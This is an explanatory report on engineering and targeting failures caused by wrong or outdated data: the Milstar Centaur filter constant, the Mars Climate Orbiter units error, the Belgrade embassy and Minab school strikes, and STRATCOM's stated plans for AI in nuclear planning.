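On 30 April 1999 the Air Force launched a Milstar military communications satellite from Cape Canaveral on a Titan IV rocket. The rocket's Centaur upper stage had to carry the satellite to an orbit 22,300 miles high. Aviation Week's *Air Force cites bad Centaur software in Milstar loss* valued the satellite at $800 million and reported the preliminary finding that the attitude control software contained an incorrect parameter. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson uses the Air Force's accident report to trace the history of that parameter in *A Systems-Theoretic Approach to Safety in Software-Intensive Systems*.

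Two programs steered the Centaur. Honeywell's program measured its position and motion, and Lockheed Martin's used the measurements to command the engines. Honeywell's program included a filter, a short calculation meant to stop the Centaur from reacting to fuel sloshing in the satellite. The filter applied five constants to the roll rate, the speed at which the Centaur turned about its long axis. Lockheed Martin's control engineers designed these constants and sent the correct values to their software colleagues in a December 1997 memo, which also gave the location of an electronic copy.

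In February 1999 a Lockheed Martin software engineer assembled the data for the flight tape, merging more than 700 constants from many sources, some on paper. The electronic file was no longer at the location given in the memo, so he started from another file that needed only the five filter values changed, and typed those in by hand. One of them should have been −1.992476, but he entered the exponent as zero instead of one, so the tape held −0.1992476, a tenth of the intended value.

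A common type of filter with five constants illustrates why this mattered so much. It computes each output from the three latest measurements and the two previous outputs. If the true roll rate is steady, the output settles at

true roll rate × s / (1 + c + d)

where s is the sum of the three constants applied to the measurements, and c and d are the constants applied to the earlier outputs. Let c be −1.992476 and, with invented values, let d be 0.993476 and s be 0.001. The divisor is then also 0.001, and a steady roll rate passes through unchanged. If c is −0.1992476 instead, the divisor is about 1.79 and the output drops to about 1/1,800 of the true rate. The Centaur's filter may have had a different form, but the result was similar. It reported a roll rate of zero or close to it.

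The flight control program therefore received almost no indication that the Centaur was rolling, and its commands made the roll worse. The fuel began to slosh and the first burn ended at the wrong time. The Centaur then used almost 85 per cent of the propellant for its small thrusters to steady itself. It tumbled through most of the second burn, soon ran out of thruster propellant, and left the satellite in a useless orbit between 549 and 3,347 miles high.

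The mission did not need the filter. The satellite's manufacturer had asked for it early in the design of the first Milstar but later told Lockheed Martin that it was unnecessary. Lockheed Martin kept it for consistency between flights.

### What each check compared

Several groups checked the software or its constants before the launch. The table shows which filter value each of them used.

| Check | Filter value used | Outcome |
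|---|---|---|
| Paper sign-off by a control engineer | Tape value and design value | He missed the difference |
| Lockheed Martin quality assurance | None | Staff confirmed the signatures |
| Lockheed Martin simulation | Design value | No error to find |
| Analex simulation, Denver | Default value | No error to find |
| Analex file comparison, Denver | Tape value and firing tables | The two matched, and both were wrong |
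| Analex design review, Cleveland | Design value | The design was correct |
| Rate check on launch day | Default value | The gyroscopes appeared to work |

The paper sign-off was the only step that compared the value on the tape with the value the designers wanted. The engineer responsible for the constants compared a printout with the list in the memo by eye, and the two documents used different number formats. One format might give −1.992476 and another −0.1992476 × 10¹, so a checker expects the numbers to look different and can easily miss a wrong exponent. The engineer also didn't know that a colleague had typed the values by hand, or that nobody would test them in a simulation. His supervisor didn't review the report.

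Quality assurance staff had judged the preparation of constants low risk because it had caused no trouble on earlier launches. Their plan required them only to check that the sign-off report had the proper signatures.

After the engineer signed the report, the wrong value became the standard for later checks. Lockheed Martin used the report's constants to produce the "truth baseline" for Analex, the company that independently verified the flight software. Analex's Denver office checked that the constants lay within an allowed range and that they matched the firing tables bit for bit, but the firing tables contained the same error. A range check was also unlikely to catch the error. In the example filter, any c between about −1.993 and 1.993 gives a stable calculation, and the wrong value lies well inside those limits.

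The independent verification missed the incorrect constant because of how Analex had divided the work. The Cleveland office verified the design of the autopilot, using a report that contained the correct constant. The Denver office verified that the software implemented the design, but its simulations used default constants because the engineers believed their simplified model of the vehicle could not test the filter properly. Nobody was assigned to compare the constant that Cleveland approved with the one on the tape. Lockheed Martin and the government had both approved this arrangement.

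The engineers were wrong about their simulations. After the accident, Analex found that its Denver simulation would have revealed the error if it had used the flight values. Lockheed Martin's own laboratory could also have run those values and would have revealed the error, but the staff had lost track of this capability during a series of corporate mergers.

Analex was a separate company, and Leveson finds that it did each part of its work correctly. Its independence helped little because its assignment left out the one comparison that would have caught the error. The bit-for-bit comparison in the Air Force's strictest review of nuclear weapon software has a similar limit, because two copies with the same wrong constant will match.

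### Warnings at the launch site

About a week before the launch, Lockheed Martin staff at Cape Canaveral noticed that the filtered roll rates were much lower than expected. On Friday 23 April one of them left a voice message for the lead control engineer in Denver and emailed her supervisor, who was on holiday until Monday. When the supervisor and the lead engineer spoke, they agreed that the latest flight tape had changed the filter values and that the roll rates should change too. This explained the difference but did not show that the new numbers were right. The Denver engineers did not ask for a printout of the data or talk to the woman who had raised the question.

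On launch day another engineer saw the low rates and checked the gyroscopes. The checking program used default constants instead of those on the tape, so it reported that the gyroscopes were sensing the Earth's rotation correctly. A third engineer noticed the rates as the service tower rolled back, but he had no reference value to compare them with, and no procedure required him to review them.

According to Leveson, staff could have identified the problem on the launch pad by monitoring or plotting the rates that the Centaur was sensing. A vehicle on the pad turns with the Earth, about 15 degrees an hour, so staff could have compared the sensed rates with a known value without relying on anyone's files.

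Managers had reduced the number of launch engineers and given the rest little guidance on what to monitor. The Air Force program office considered the Centaur software mature and stable, so it had nobody permanently assigned to it and focused on hardware. Warwick reported in the trade press that a review team Lockheed Martin set up afterwards found "more emphasis on cost than appropriate". Warwick attributes the loss to an untested software change, which is a fair summary only if "software" includes the constants, because the software had been tested extensively without them.

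### The wrong units on the way to Mars

NASA launched Mars Climate Orbiter in December 1998 to study Martian weather and relay signals from a lander. The spacecraft controlled its orientation with spinning wheels and periodically fired small thrusters to remove the momentum that built up in them. Each firing also changed the spacecraft's course slightly. A program on the ground calculated the size of each push and wrote it to a file for the navigators.

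According to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999), the project's specification required the file to be in newton-seconds, but the program wrote it in pound-seconds. A pound of force is 4.45 newtons, so the navigators, who took the numbers as metric, underestimated each push by that factor.

A push of 10 newton-seconds, for example, would have appeared as 2.25. The missing 7.75 newton-seconds would change the orbiter's speed by about 1.2 centimetres per second, based on its launch mass of 629 kilograms. Over 100 days, that would shift its position by about 106 kilometres, leaving aside gravity and later course corrections. The thrusters also fired 10 to 14 times more often than the navigators had expected.

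The spacecraft's software made the same calculation correctly, in metric units. The spacecraft routinely transmitted the results to Earth, but the navigators did not learn this until long after launch. The board thought that comparing these results with the tracking data early on might have uncovered the mistake.

Formatting errors kept the navigators from using the ground files until April 1999. Within about a week, they saw that the files understated the effect of the firings. They had difficulty finding out why, because they tracked the spacecraft by the Doppler shift of its signal, which shows motion only towards or away from the Earth, and most of each push was sideways. They also relied on email instead of the project's formal procedure for reporting anomalies, and the problem remained unresolved.

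The last course correction, on 15 September, should have brought the spacecraft to 226 kilometres above Mars at its closest. Over the following week the navigators' estimate fell to between 150 and 170 kilometres, and about an hour before the spacecraft fired its main engine to enter orbit, it fell to as little as 110. The team discussed another correction but had not prepared for one. With the units corrected, the estimate was 57 kilometres, and the spacecraft could not be expected to survive below 80.

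The board was less certain about verification than about the cause. End-to-end testing of the ground program "did not appear to be accomplished", and it was unclear whether anyone had independently verified the ground software. The team either had not completed its checks of the interfaces between ground systems or had done them "with insufficient rigor". The board also found that staff lacked training in recognising this program as critical to the mission and treating it that way.

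In the announcement reproduced in SpaceRef's *Mars Climate Orbiter Team Finds Likely Cause of Loss*, NASA blamed the checks that should have detected the error rather than the error itself. NASA's later safety bulletin, *The Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap* (2009), attributes the loss to a failure to verify that the navigation software met its requirements.

### Flight software that worked as designed

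The flight software on both missions worked as designed. Leveson writes of the two Centaur programs that "neither failed", because each operated correctly on the instructions and data it received. More tests of the same code with the same default constants would also have passed.

The two errors arose differently. On the Titan mission a person mistyped a number. A review of the code could not have found the mistake, and the assurance effort did not cover the data. The Mars error was in the code of the ground program that produced the data, so a careful review of that program against its specification should have found it. The project had the right specification but did not use it properly in developing and testing the software, and the assurance effort gave the program too little attention.

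Both were failures of fidelity to the plan, since the engineers had specified the right constant and the right units.

The Centaur's flight software could perhaps have rejected a roll rate of almost zero while the vehicle was visibly unstable. The accident report did not explore this, and Leveson cautions that the Centaur may have had no safe way to recover even if its software had detected the fault.

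She argues more generally that safety is a property of a whole system, so nobody can judge a software component safe without knowing how people will use its output. This supports some scrutiny of planning tools, but not necessarily the strictest review for every tool, since a reliable comparison of five numbers would have saved the Milstar satellite.

### How far the comparison with missiles goes

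Minuteman has protections that the Titan mission lacked. Lockheed Martin had no documented process for creating or verifying the flight constants, whereas the Air Force uses certified programs to verify Minuteman's launch site and execution plan data. Such a program, given the designers' values, would have caught the wrong exponent immediately. Two-person control might have helped less, since a second engineer looked at the number and approved it. The Titan error most closely parallels a possible error in Minuteman's target cases, for which no certified checker is named in the public rules.

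A wrong target would also give less warning than either of these errors did. The filter constant produced odd readings on the launch pad, and the orbiter's tracking data looked wrong for months, but wrong coordinates in a missile may not produce any unusual readings.

The two losses cannot show how often such errors occur. A workshop presentation by NASA (2024) includes both in a catalogue of 55 significant software incidents between 1962 and 2023, but such a catalogue leaves out missions on which every constant was right or somebody caught the mistake in time. It therefore cannot be used to estimate the chance that a wrong value reaches a missile.

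The organisations also differ, and conditions at Lockheed Martin in the late 1990s, after mergers and staff cuts, may not resemble those in a missile targeting squadron. But Leveson (2020), writing about nuclear command and control, warns that organisational and social factors contributed at least as much as technical ones to the best-investigated major accidents. A certified checker can flag a number that looks wrong, but somebody still has to investigate it. The launch at Cape Canaveral went ahead even though three people had noticed the low roll rates.

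## Old or wrong target data in conventional air strikes

On both space missions, the engineers had specified the right values and the errors came later. An attack can also go wrong because the planners were mistaken about what stood at the aim point, even if every later step works. The United States has never carried out its nuclear war plan, so the evidence comes from conventional wars. The American government has explained one such attack in detail, the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Reporters have pieced together much of another, the 2026 strike on a school at Minab, Iran.

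### From a street address to coordinates

At about midnight on 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American B-2 bomber dropped five satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The bombs killed three Chinese journalists and injured about 20 embassy staff. *Pickering on Embassy Bombing* (1999) gives the explanation that the State Department presented in Beijing that June. CIA director George Tenet gave a similar explanation to a House committee in July, in the CIA's *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (1999).

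The intended target was the headquarters of the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement, which served the Yugoslav military. The CIA had the building's street address, Bulevar Umetnosti 2, but the bombs needed coordinates. In mid-April an intelligence officer looked for the building on two commercial maps, from 1989 and 1996, and on an American government map from 1997, but none of them marked it.

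The officer therefore estimated the directorate's location from other streets. The 1997 map showed two hotels and a party headquarters about a mile to the east, and the officer knew their street addresses. He or she drew parallel lines from these buildings to Bulevar Umetnosti and applied their house numbers to the points where the lines met it. This method works only if buildings on parallel streets are numbered in step, with odd and even numbers on the same sides. If buildings stand 30 metres apart, for example, and the numbering on one street starts ten buildings further along than on the next, the estimate is off by 300 metres. Several of the assumptions were wrong in Belgrade. The building the officer chose was the Chinese embassy, about 300 metres from the directorate.

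The American military teaches such techniques for finding distant points on the ground. Tenet said they give only an approximate location and should not be used for air strikes. A soldier who arrives 300 metres from the right building can still find it by looking around and asking, but a guided bomb can't correct the error in this way.

The CIA reviewed the proposed target at three meetings, where nobody explained or questioned the method. The package sent to the military contained no warning that the location was an estimate, so reviewers at European Command and on the Joint Staff assumed it was accurate. The CIA also had little practice at choosing targets, and according to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA's One Choice of Target in War Led to Embassy Blast* (1999), it picked no other target in the 11-week campaign. Other intelligence agencies should have evaluated the package too, but nobody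 outside the Defense Department examined it after European Command submitted it.

John Hamre, the deputy defense secretary, testified at the same hearing. In *Inadvertent Bombing of the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade, Yugoslavia, May 7, 1999*, Hamre (1999) said that officers who approve targets ask whether a target is legitimate, what its destruction would achieve and what else the attack might damage. They normally take the coordinates for granted. He believed that senior officers would have questioned the location if the target folder had described how the analyst found it. This is plausible, since even an officer with no training in map-reading could see that an estimate from house numbers a mile away might be wrong. The coordinates alone did not show that the location was an estimate, because estimated coordinates can have as many decimal places as surveyed ones.

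### Databases that shared an old address

The planners had another safeguard, a list of places that aircraft must not hit. They checked several databases for an embassy, hospital, school or place of worship near the supposed location of the directorate, and found none. The Chinese embassy had moved in 1996, but every database still placed it at its old site, about four miles away. Satellite images showed no flags or other markings.

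The correct address was in the telephone book, the diplomatic list and a 1997 report in the US government's files. American officials had visited the building, but nobody had entered the address in the databases. Tenet explained that the agencies had built the databases to catalogue targets, so embassies received little attention, and that managers often cut database work first when resources were short.

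Pickering acknowledged that the target database and the no-strike list "were not independently constructed". When staff checked one against the other, both contained the same old address for the embassy. European Command's check of the coordinates was even weaker, because its staff compared the target's data sheet with the entry that an analyst at the national mapping agency had put into the database. This could reveal a copying error, but not whether the directorate was in the building. Pickering and Tenet both called the process circular.

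Some invented figures illustrate why the shared source mattered. Suppose one embassy record in 20 has an outdated address. If three offices compile their records separately and their mistakes are independent, all three have the wrong address in one case in 8,000. If two of the offices copy the third, all three are wrong in one case in 20, and a reviewer gains nothing by consulting more than one. Offices that compile their records separately will still make the same mistake if they all use the same old diplomatic directory. A reviewer therefore needs to know where each record came from.

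Tenet called the databases the "critical linchpin" of the failure and said that correct ones would have prevented it. That is probably true of the embassy, but the more basic failure was that nobody confirmed the location of the directorate itself. Checking a no-strike list can reveal a mislocated target only if the wrong building is on the list. If the officer's lines had led to a block of flats, accurate embassy records would not have helped.

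An intelligence officer whose job had nothing to do with the target came close to stopping the strike. The officer learned of the nomination by chance and had seen information a few years earlier that placed the directorate a block away. On 4 May the officer telephoned the campaign's task force in Naples and that evening found more evidence, but left for training before passing it on. Back at work on the afternoon of 7 May, the officer discovered that the directorate was on that night's target list. By the time the officer reached someone in Naples, the bomber was on its way. The Naples staff later said they had understood that the building might not be the headquarters but was still a legitimate target belonging to the directorate.

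This was the only check in either account that used independent knowledge of the directorate's location, and it happened by accident. As with the low roll rates at Cape Canaveral, someone noticed a real discrepancy but could not get it resolved in time.

Hamre said that NATO had attacked more than 900 targets and that he knew of no other that planners had located in the wrong building. That is an error rate of about 0.1 per cent, but the true rate may be higher. The Pentagon had not yet found the cause of 14 of the campaign's 30 incidents of unintended damage, and a bomb on the wrong warehouse would probably have attracted less attention than one on an embassy.

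### China's rejection of the explanation

China took its protest to the UN Security Council within hours. In the United Nations' *China, at Security Council Meeting, Registers Strongest Possible Protest* (1999), its representative accused NATO of a flagrant attack. When Pickering presented the American findings in June, the Chinese government replied that it could not accept that the bombing was a mistake. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *U.S.-led NATO's Attack on the Chinese Embassy* (2000) lists five objections:

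- The United States could not have been ignorant of the embassy's location.
- It knew the layout of the foreign missions in Belgrade.
- It made no sense to locate a target for an air strike with an army field technique.
- The United States updates its target databases frequently and clearly separates targets from protected sites.
- It was inconceivable that the review process had missed the error.

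The first two objections are partly right, because by Pickering's account many American officials knew where the embassy was. But their knowledge could help only if somebody consulted them or recorded it. Tenet's description of neglected databases contradicts the fourth objection. The other two amount to the claim that such a capable military could not have been so careless. Pickering replied that the bombing had damaged American diplomacy when Washington needed China's support over Kosovo, and that some of the errors dated from 1997, when nobody could have planned for this war.

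The United States later paid China $4.5 million for the casualties and $28 million for the damage to the embassy. The payments did not settle the dispute, because the United States had offered the money for the victims as a voluntary (*ex gratia*) payment and China still demanded that it punish those responsible.

If the attack was deliberate, it is not evidence of errors in target data. There is reason to be cautious about the American account, because it comes from the government that dropped the bombs. It still seems more likely, because it requires only ordinary mistakes and includes admissions that embarrassed several agencies.

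### Who struck the school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli air campaign against Iran, missiles struck the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. The school was next to a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers died. Later reports put the toll at more than 150, including at least 123 children.

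A UN fact-finding mission reported in September that it had found reasonable grounds to believe the United States was responsible for the Minab school strike, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*. The mission also concluded that it was an indiscriminate attack and a war crime. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than the proof a criminal court requires. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of an American Tomahawk cruise missile, which Iran does not have.

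According to anonymous officials, a US military investigation also preliminarily found the United States responsible for the missile. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) cites a New York Times report of 11 March on this finding. KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* carries a CNN report of similar findings, based on two sources. Two sources also told Reuters (2026) that outdated targeting data might be the cause.

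The Trump administration at first tried to blame Iranian forces. Accounts of its later position differ. Outlook India reports that the administration denied the UN mission's claims, while Zee News reports that it has not disputed responsibility. Both reports could be true if the administration rejects the charge of a war crime but does not deny that the missile was American.

The Pentagon's findings would settle much of this. Members of Congress demanded their release in July, according to *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026). In October officials planned to withhold the report until after the November elections at the earliest, although it had been nearly complete for months, according to *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* (The Straits Times). The investigation was officially still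 open. In November Iran said it had begun legal proceedings in the United States and four European countries, according to *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (Sputnik, 2026), a Russian state media report that relies on an Iranian broadcaster.

The evidence that an American missile hit the school is therefore strong, but the explanation of how it happened comes almost entirely from anonymous officials.

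### What the planners had in their records

Officers at US Central Command, which ran the American campaign, created the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to a press report quoted in Lawyers, Guns & Money's *We Own the Minab Strike* (2026). The school building had once been part of the base. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* summarises a CNN investigation of what followed. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* and Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* summarise one by Bloomberg. Together they give this history:

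| Date | Reported event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Satellite images show the school and the base in one compound | Straight Arrow News |
| 2016 | Images show a fence between them and a separate school entrance | Straight Arrow News |
| 2018 | Images show a football pitch, brightly painted walls and play markings | Zee News |
| 2019 | An analyst records changes at the site in a system separate from the main targeting database | The Free Press Journal |
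| Later years | Staff review the building again, but nobody updates the main database | Zee News |
| February 2026 | The main database still lists the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility | The Free Press Journal |

The analyst's note resembles the 1997 report that gave the Chinese embassy's correct address. In both cases someone in the government had recorded the right information where the people choosing targets would not see it. After the Belgrade bombing, Tenet announced faster procedures for critical database updates and a requirement to report when embassies moved. In the Minab case the analyst did report a change, but in the wrong system.

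The New York Times found that targeting officials used satellite images about seven years old that did not show the school. This is hard to reconcile with the table, because images from 2018 already showed a football pitch. The officials' images may have been older than reported, or not detailed enough to show what the building was for.

CNN's sources said the Pentagon's targeting systems had marked some Iranian records as outdated and in need of review. The records came from the Modernized Integrated Database and from MARS, its planned replacement. Three sources said senior commanders approved some strikes anyway. Two of them said the commanders did so for "expediency" while hurrying to build target lists, and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school.

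The CNN and Bloomberg reports are compatible, because the systems could have carried a general warning that records were old while the specific information about the school stayed in a separate tool. If so, one check worked and people overrode it. A warning that a record needs review is easier to dismiss than a note that the building may now be a school, especially when many records carry the same warning.

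Specialists in preventing civilian harm might have caught the error, but officials told Bloomberg that no such specialist reviewed the site. Former personnel told ProPublica that the administration had eliminated about 90 per cent of that work across the Pentagon. Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one but later regained a few posts.

### The part played by Maven

Central Command used the Maven Smart System, an AI-supported platform made by Palantir, to prepare the campaign. Maven combines more than 150 data inputs and helps staff organise intelligence and process possible targets. People familiar with the Pentagon's review told Bloomberg that Maven helped staff do in minutes much of the target work that had taken hours in earlier conflicts.

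The same investigation reported that some staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to notice old or contradictory intelligence. There is no evidence that Maven malfunctioned or chose the school by itself. Palantir said it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in them, and that there was no evidence that its software was at fault.

Both the officials' criticism and Palantir's defence may be right, because a program can work as its maker intended while its users rely on it for a check it does not perform. Having 150 inputs may have encouraged this by looking like a great deal of confirmation. But if only one input determined whether the building was military, the others could not correct it. The Belgrade reviewers made much the same mistake with far simpler tools when they treated several copies of one address as several sources.

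After the strike, Palantir added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the new functions told Bloomberg that they had already found some anomalies. Software can therefore help with this kind of check if it can access the record containing the correction. It is unclear whether the tool with the 2019 note was among Maven's inputs.

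The pace of the strikes increased the risk from these weaknesses. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, slightly more than Hamre's figure for NATO's whole 78-day campaign. At his rate of one mislocated target in about 900, such a day would include about one error even if the checking were as good as in 1999. Officials told Bloomberg that the pace left less time for checking.

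### Fixed targets and longer preparation

Both attacks went wrong because the plans were incorrect. In Belgrade, the planners wanted to hit a legitimate target but had the wrong location for it. "Our weapons hit the target they were aimed at," Pickering told the Chinese government. At Minab, if the reports are right, the planners had the right coordinates for a building that was no longer military.

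These errors need different remedies. A second, independent attempt to locate the directorate would probably have prevented the strike on the embassy. At Minab, a second survey would have confirmed the school's coordinates, but only rechecking the site or the analyst's note would have shown that the site was no longer a target.

Tests of the bombs, missiles or aircraft would not have revealed either error, and the crews could not have caught them. The B-2's crew could have plotted the coordinates on the government's 1997 map, but the map showed only an unidentified building there. This weakens the Air Force's argument that a crew supplies human intent by entering targeting data, since the crew intended to bomb the directorate.

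Many nuclear targets are less prone to these mistakes. Hamre pointed out that an oil refinery is much easier to locate than an office building in a city, because it is large and has a distinctive shape. A missile silo or a bomber base has the same advantage, and neither is likely to be converted to civilian use, such as a school, without anyone noticing. Tenet said that military targets had top priority in the databases. But a nuclear planner would have as much trouble locating a headquarters in a city office as the CIA did.

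A nuclear weapon can destroy buildings well beyond 300 metres, so an error of that size might make little difference to what it destroys. Even with better data, planners could not save a school beside a base by moving the aim point from one building to the next. The data would matter earlier, when planners and lawyers estimate how many civilians an attack would kill and decide whether to attack the base at all. An old record could make that estimate too low even if the base was a correct target.

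Nuclear planners have usually had months to prepare, so reviewers have more time to check the records, but the records also have more time to go out of date. The fence at Minab had been standing for about ten years, and staff had looked at the record during that time. Planners also risk using outdated pairings of weapon and target when they carry them over from one nuclear plan to the next. If STRATCOM prepared an option in a day, its planners would be under pressure much like Central Command's.

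The Defense Intelligence Agency, which reportedly supplied the old data for Minab, also maintains records that nuclear planning starts from. It may well check its nuclear target records more often, so the Minab case doesn't show that they are poor. But if a record is wrong, comparing the outputs of the programs that use it is circular, as European Command's check was, because the programs all rely on the same record.

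In conventional campaigns, the military discovers some targeting errors after it strikes. The Pentagon knew within hours that it had bombed an embassy, and it then corrected its databases. Nobody has attacked the targets in the nuclear plan, so a wrong record there could be discovered this way only after a nuclear strike.

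## STRATCOM and AI for planning, 2024 to 2026

While Central Command was using AI to prepare conventional strikes on Iran, STRATCOM's commanders were describing their own plans for AI. They have spoken mainly about using it to protect communications networks, sort intelligence and help leaders decide quickly. They have said little about using it to choose nuclear targets or assign weapons to them, and in the statements discussed here they name no AI program that does either.

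The possible effects of a software error depend on what the software is used for. An error in software that helps build a strike option might move an aim point or distort the estimate of success that advisers give the President, while an error in software that looks for intruders on a network cannot move an aim point. The commanders rarely specify what kind of software they mean, though they often pair "artificial intelligence" with "machine learning", in which a program derives its rules from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote.

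### General Cotton, 2024 and 2025

General Anthony Cotton took command of STRATCOM in December 2022. In August 2024 he told reporters that AI could help people analyse large amounts of intelligence and surveillance data, according to The Washington Times (2024). He said American strategic forces do not let AI authorise nuclear operations, and that the command had no plans for a real version of WOPR, the computer that controls the nuclear arsenal in the 1983 film *WarGames*. These remarks cover intelligence analysis and launch authority but not planning, although the results of intelligence analysis can end up in a target record.

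Cotton came closer to discussing planning that October, in his *2024 Department of Defense Intelligence Information System worldwide conference keynote address* (2024). 404 Media's *Why the US General In Charge of Nuclear Weapons Said He Needs AI* quotes him as saying that the United States was developing "AI-enabled, human led, decision support tools" for "complex, time sensitive scenarios". That description could cover a display of incoming missiles, which is part of warning, or a program that compares strike options, which is part of planning.

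Press coverage of the speech focused on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems that warn of an attack and connect the President with the forces. Breaking Defense (2024) reported that Cotton wanted AI to help make these systems more resilient. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI ‘Will Enhance’ Nuclear Command and Control, Says STRATCOM Boss* (2024) quotes the limit he set on AI's role: "we must never allow artificial intelligence to make those decisions for us." In November he said much the same at a Washington research institute. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *STRATCOM Boss*, he wanted AI to process data about nuclear weapons more efficiently, and he wanted people to decide what to do with the weapons.

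An officer who talks about AI for nuclear command and control may have planning in mind without using the word. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* notes that American doctrine divides nuclear command and control into five functions, which are planning, managing the forces, monitoring the situation, making decisions and directing the forces.

The fullest account is Cotton's written testimony to the Senate in March 2025, *Statement of General Anthony J. Cotton* (Cotton, 2025). It discusses AI and cybersecurity under one heading, and does not mention planning there. Cotton wanted AI and data analytics for cyber defence of the NC3 networks, to provide "improved situational awareness and timely response". He also wrote more broadly that STRATCOM would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making" and needed more data scientists to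 do so. He saw opportunities for "adopting AI/ML into the nuclear systems architecture", which suggests that most of this work still lay ahead.

In the same testimony, Cotton also describes a planning problem that AI might help with. National policy requires STRATCOM to include non-nuclear forces in nuclear plans where they can help. STRATCOM and seven other commands were in the middle of a two-year test of how to develop these combined options in peacetime so that staff could refine them in a crisis. Adding non-nuclear forces gives planners many more combinations to consider, but Cotton does not connect this problem with AI.

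### Admiral Correll, 2025 and 2026

Admiral Richard Correll, who had been deputy commander, took over in December 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). In his written answers to the Senate before his confirmation, *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll*, he mentioned AI when discussing the training of senior officers and the electromagnetic spectrum, the radio and other frequencies that military equipment uses. STRATCOM was building an "automated and AI-ready capability" to give commanders a better picture of the spectrum. When the senators asked how he would help other commands plan for nuclear use in their regions, he promised to coordinate the commands' plans and did not mention AI.

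Correll's opening remarks at a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing in March 2026 do not mention AI either (transcript, *To Receive Testimony on the Posture of United States Space Command*, 2026). When Senator Deb Fischer asked about technology from private companies, Correll described a facility linked to the University of Nebraska where the command looks at what smaller firms offer. He said this was for NC3 and the spectrum.

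In August 2026 Correll opened STRATCOM's annual Deterrence Symposium in Omaha. Defense Daily's *STRATCOM* reports that he listed the integration of AI among the Pentagon's modernisation efforts, along with new missiles, submarines, bombers and communications. This listing does not identify a use for the AI.

Breaking Defense's *‘No such thing as a regional conflict anymore,’ STRATCOM chief says* (2026) reports that Correll's main theme at an intelligence technology conference in Tampa that month was that control of information may come to matter as much as control of territory. GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander* has the clearest reference to planning in any of these statements, quoting Correll as saying that the first nation to harness AI responsibly for "sensing, analysis, planning, logistics and command and control" would have "a profound, possibly existential advantage". He was speaking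 about nations and their armed forces in general. The remark shows that he considers planning a proper use of AI, but it is not evidence that STRATCOM uses AI to write the nuclear war plan.

According to Eurasia Review's *USSTRATCOM Commander* (2026), Correll also warned that adversaries might use AI to speed up their targeting, which would leave less time for decisions and increase the risk of escalation. An adversary could presumably say the same about faster American targeting. Supporters of faster planning should take that risk into account, though it does not make the American tools a mistake, since a country that falls behind may be even worse off.

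### What exists and what is planned

The projects in these accounts are mostly neither nuclear planning tools nor finished AI systems.

| Project | Purpose | Role of AI | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision support tools | Helping leaders respond when time is short | "AI-enabled" | In development, October 2024 | 404 Media |
| Cyber Instrumentation Pilot | Protecting NC3 networks | Works with other analytic tools; use of AI not stated | Pilot, March 2025 | Cotton |
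| Spectrum picture | Showing commanders the electromagnetic environment | "AI-ready" | In development, October 2025 | Correll |
| Electromagnetic Battle Management-Joint | Planning and risk analysis for use of the spectrum | None stated | Launched by October 2025 | Correll |

The last of these is a tool for planning the use of frequencies, and Correll does not describe it as AI. The decision support tools are the most likely to be used in nuclear planning, but Cotton's description is too general to show whether they would be.

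Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, judge that AI in nuclear operations is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, though work continues in areas such as the cyber defence of nuclear command, control and communications. The department has concentrated on AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, and it used AI for analysis and planning in the Iran campaign. The planning that Scharre and Depp describe is conventional.

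The two kinds of planning are becoming harder to separate. If planners want an 85 per cent damage expectancy against a bunker, they must take into account a bomber's chance of getting past the air defences, here 80 per cent. If each weapon also has a 90 per cent chance of surviving before launch, 85 per cent reliability and a 90 per cent probability of damage, the chance that at least one succeeds is 55 per cent with one weapon, 80 per cent with two and 91 per cent with three, so the planners need three.

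Now suppose a conventional planning tool predicts that cruise missiles will first destroy the main radar, which raises the bomber's chance of getting through to 95 per cent. Two weapons then give an 88 per cent chance of destroying the bunker, so the planners drop the third. If the tool was too optimistic and the radar survives, the nuclear plan falls short of its goal, even though the tool never handled a nuclear weapon or a nuclear target. Nobody has reported such a case, but the policy that Cotton describes makes it possible. A tool that was too pessimistic would lead planners to assign more nuclear weapons to the bunker than they needed.

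### From a machine-made record to a target list

AI could also enter nuclear planning much earlier, through the intelligence records. The Defense Intelligence Agency is replacing its old targeting database with the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System (MARS). STRATCOM's planners select nuclear targets from the agency's records, so they will presumably rely on MARS once the replacement is complete.

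An error would have to get past several people to reach a weapon. Software, perhaps at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, might wrongly mark an object in a satellite image. An analyst might accept the mark and enter it in the database. A STRATCOM planner would have to nominate the site for the National Target Base, and other people would vet it, choose an aim point and assign a weapon. The programs that prepare mission data would then pass the mistake on to the missile uncorrected.

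Little is public about the first two steps, and almost nothing about the third. It is unclear how much of a MARS record may be written or changed by software without an analyst's approval, or whether a nuclear planner can see which parts came from software.

The second point could matter, since Hamre thought officers would have questioned the Belgrade target if they had seen a note on the method. If a label showed that software had identified a building, from which image and with what confidence, reviewers would have a basis for questioning the identification.

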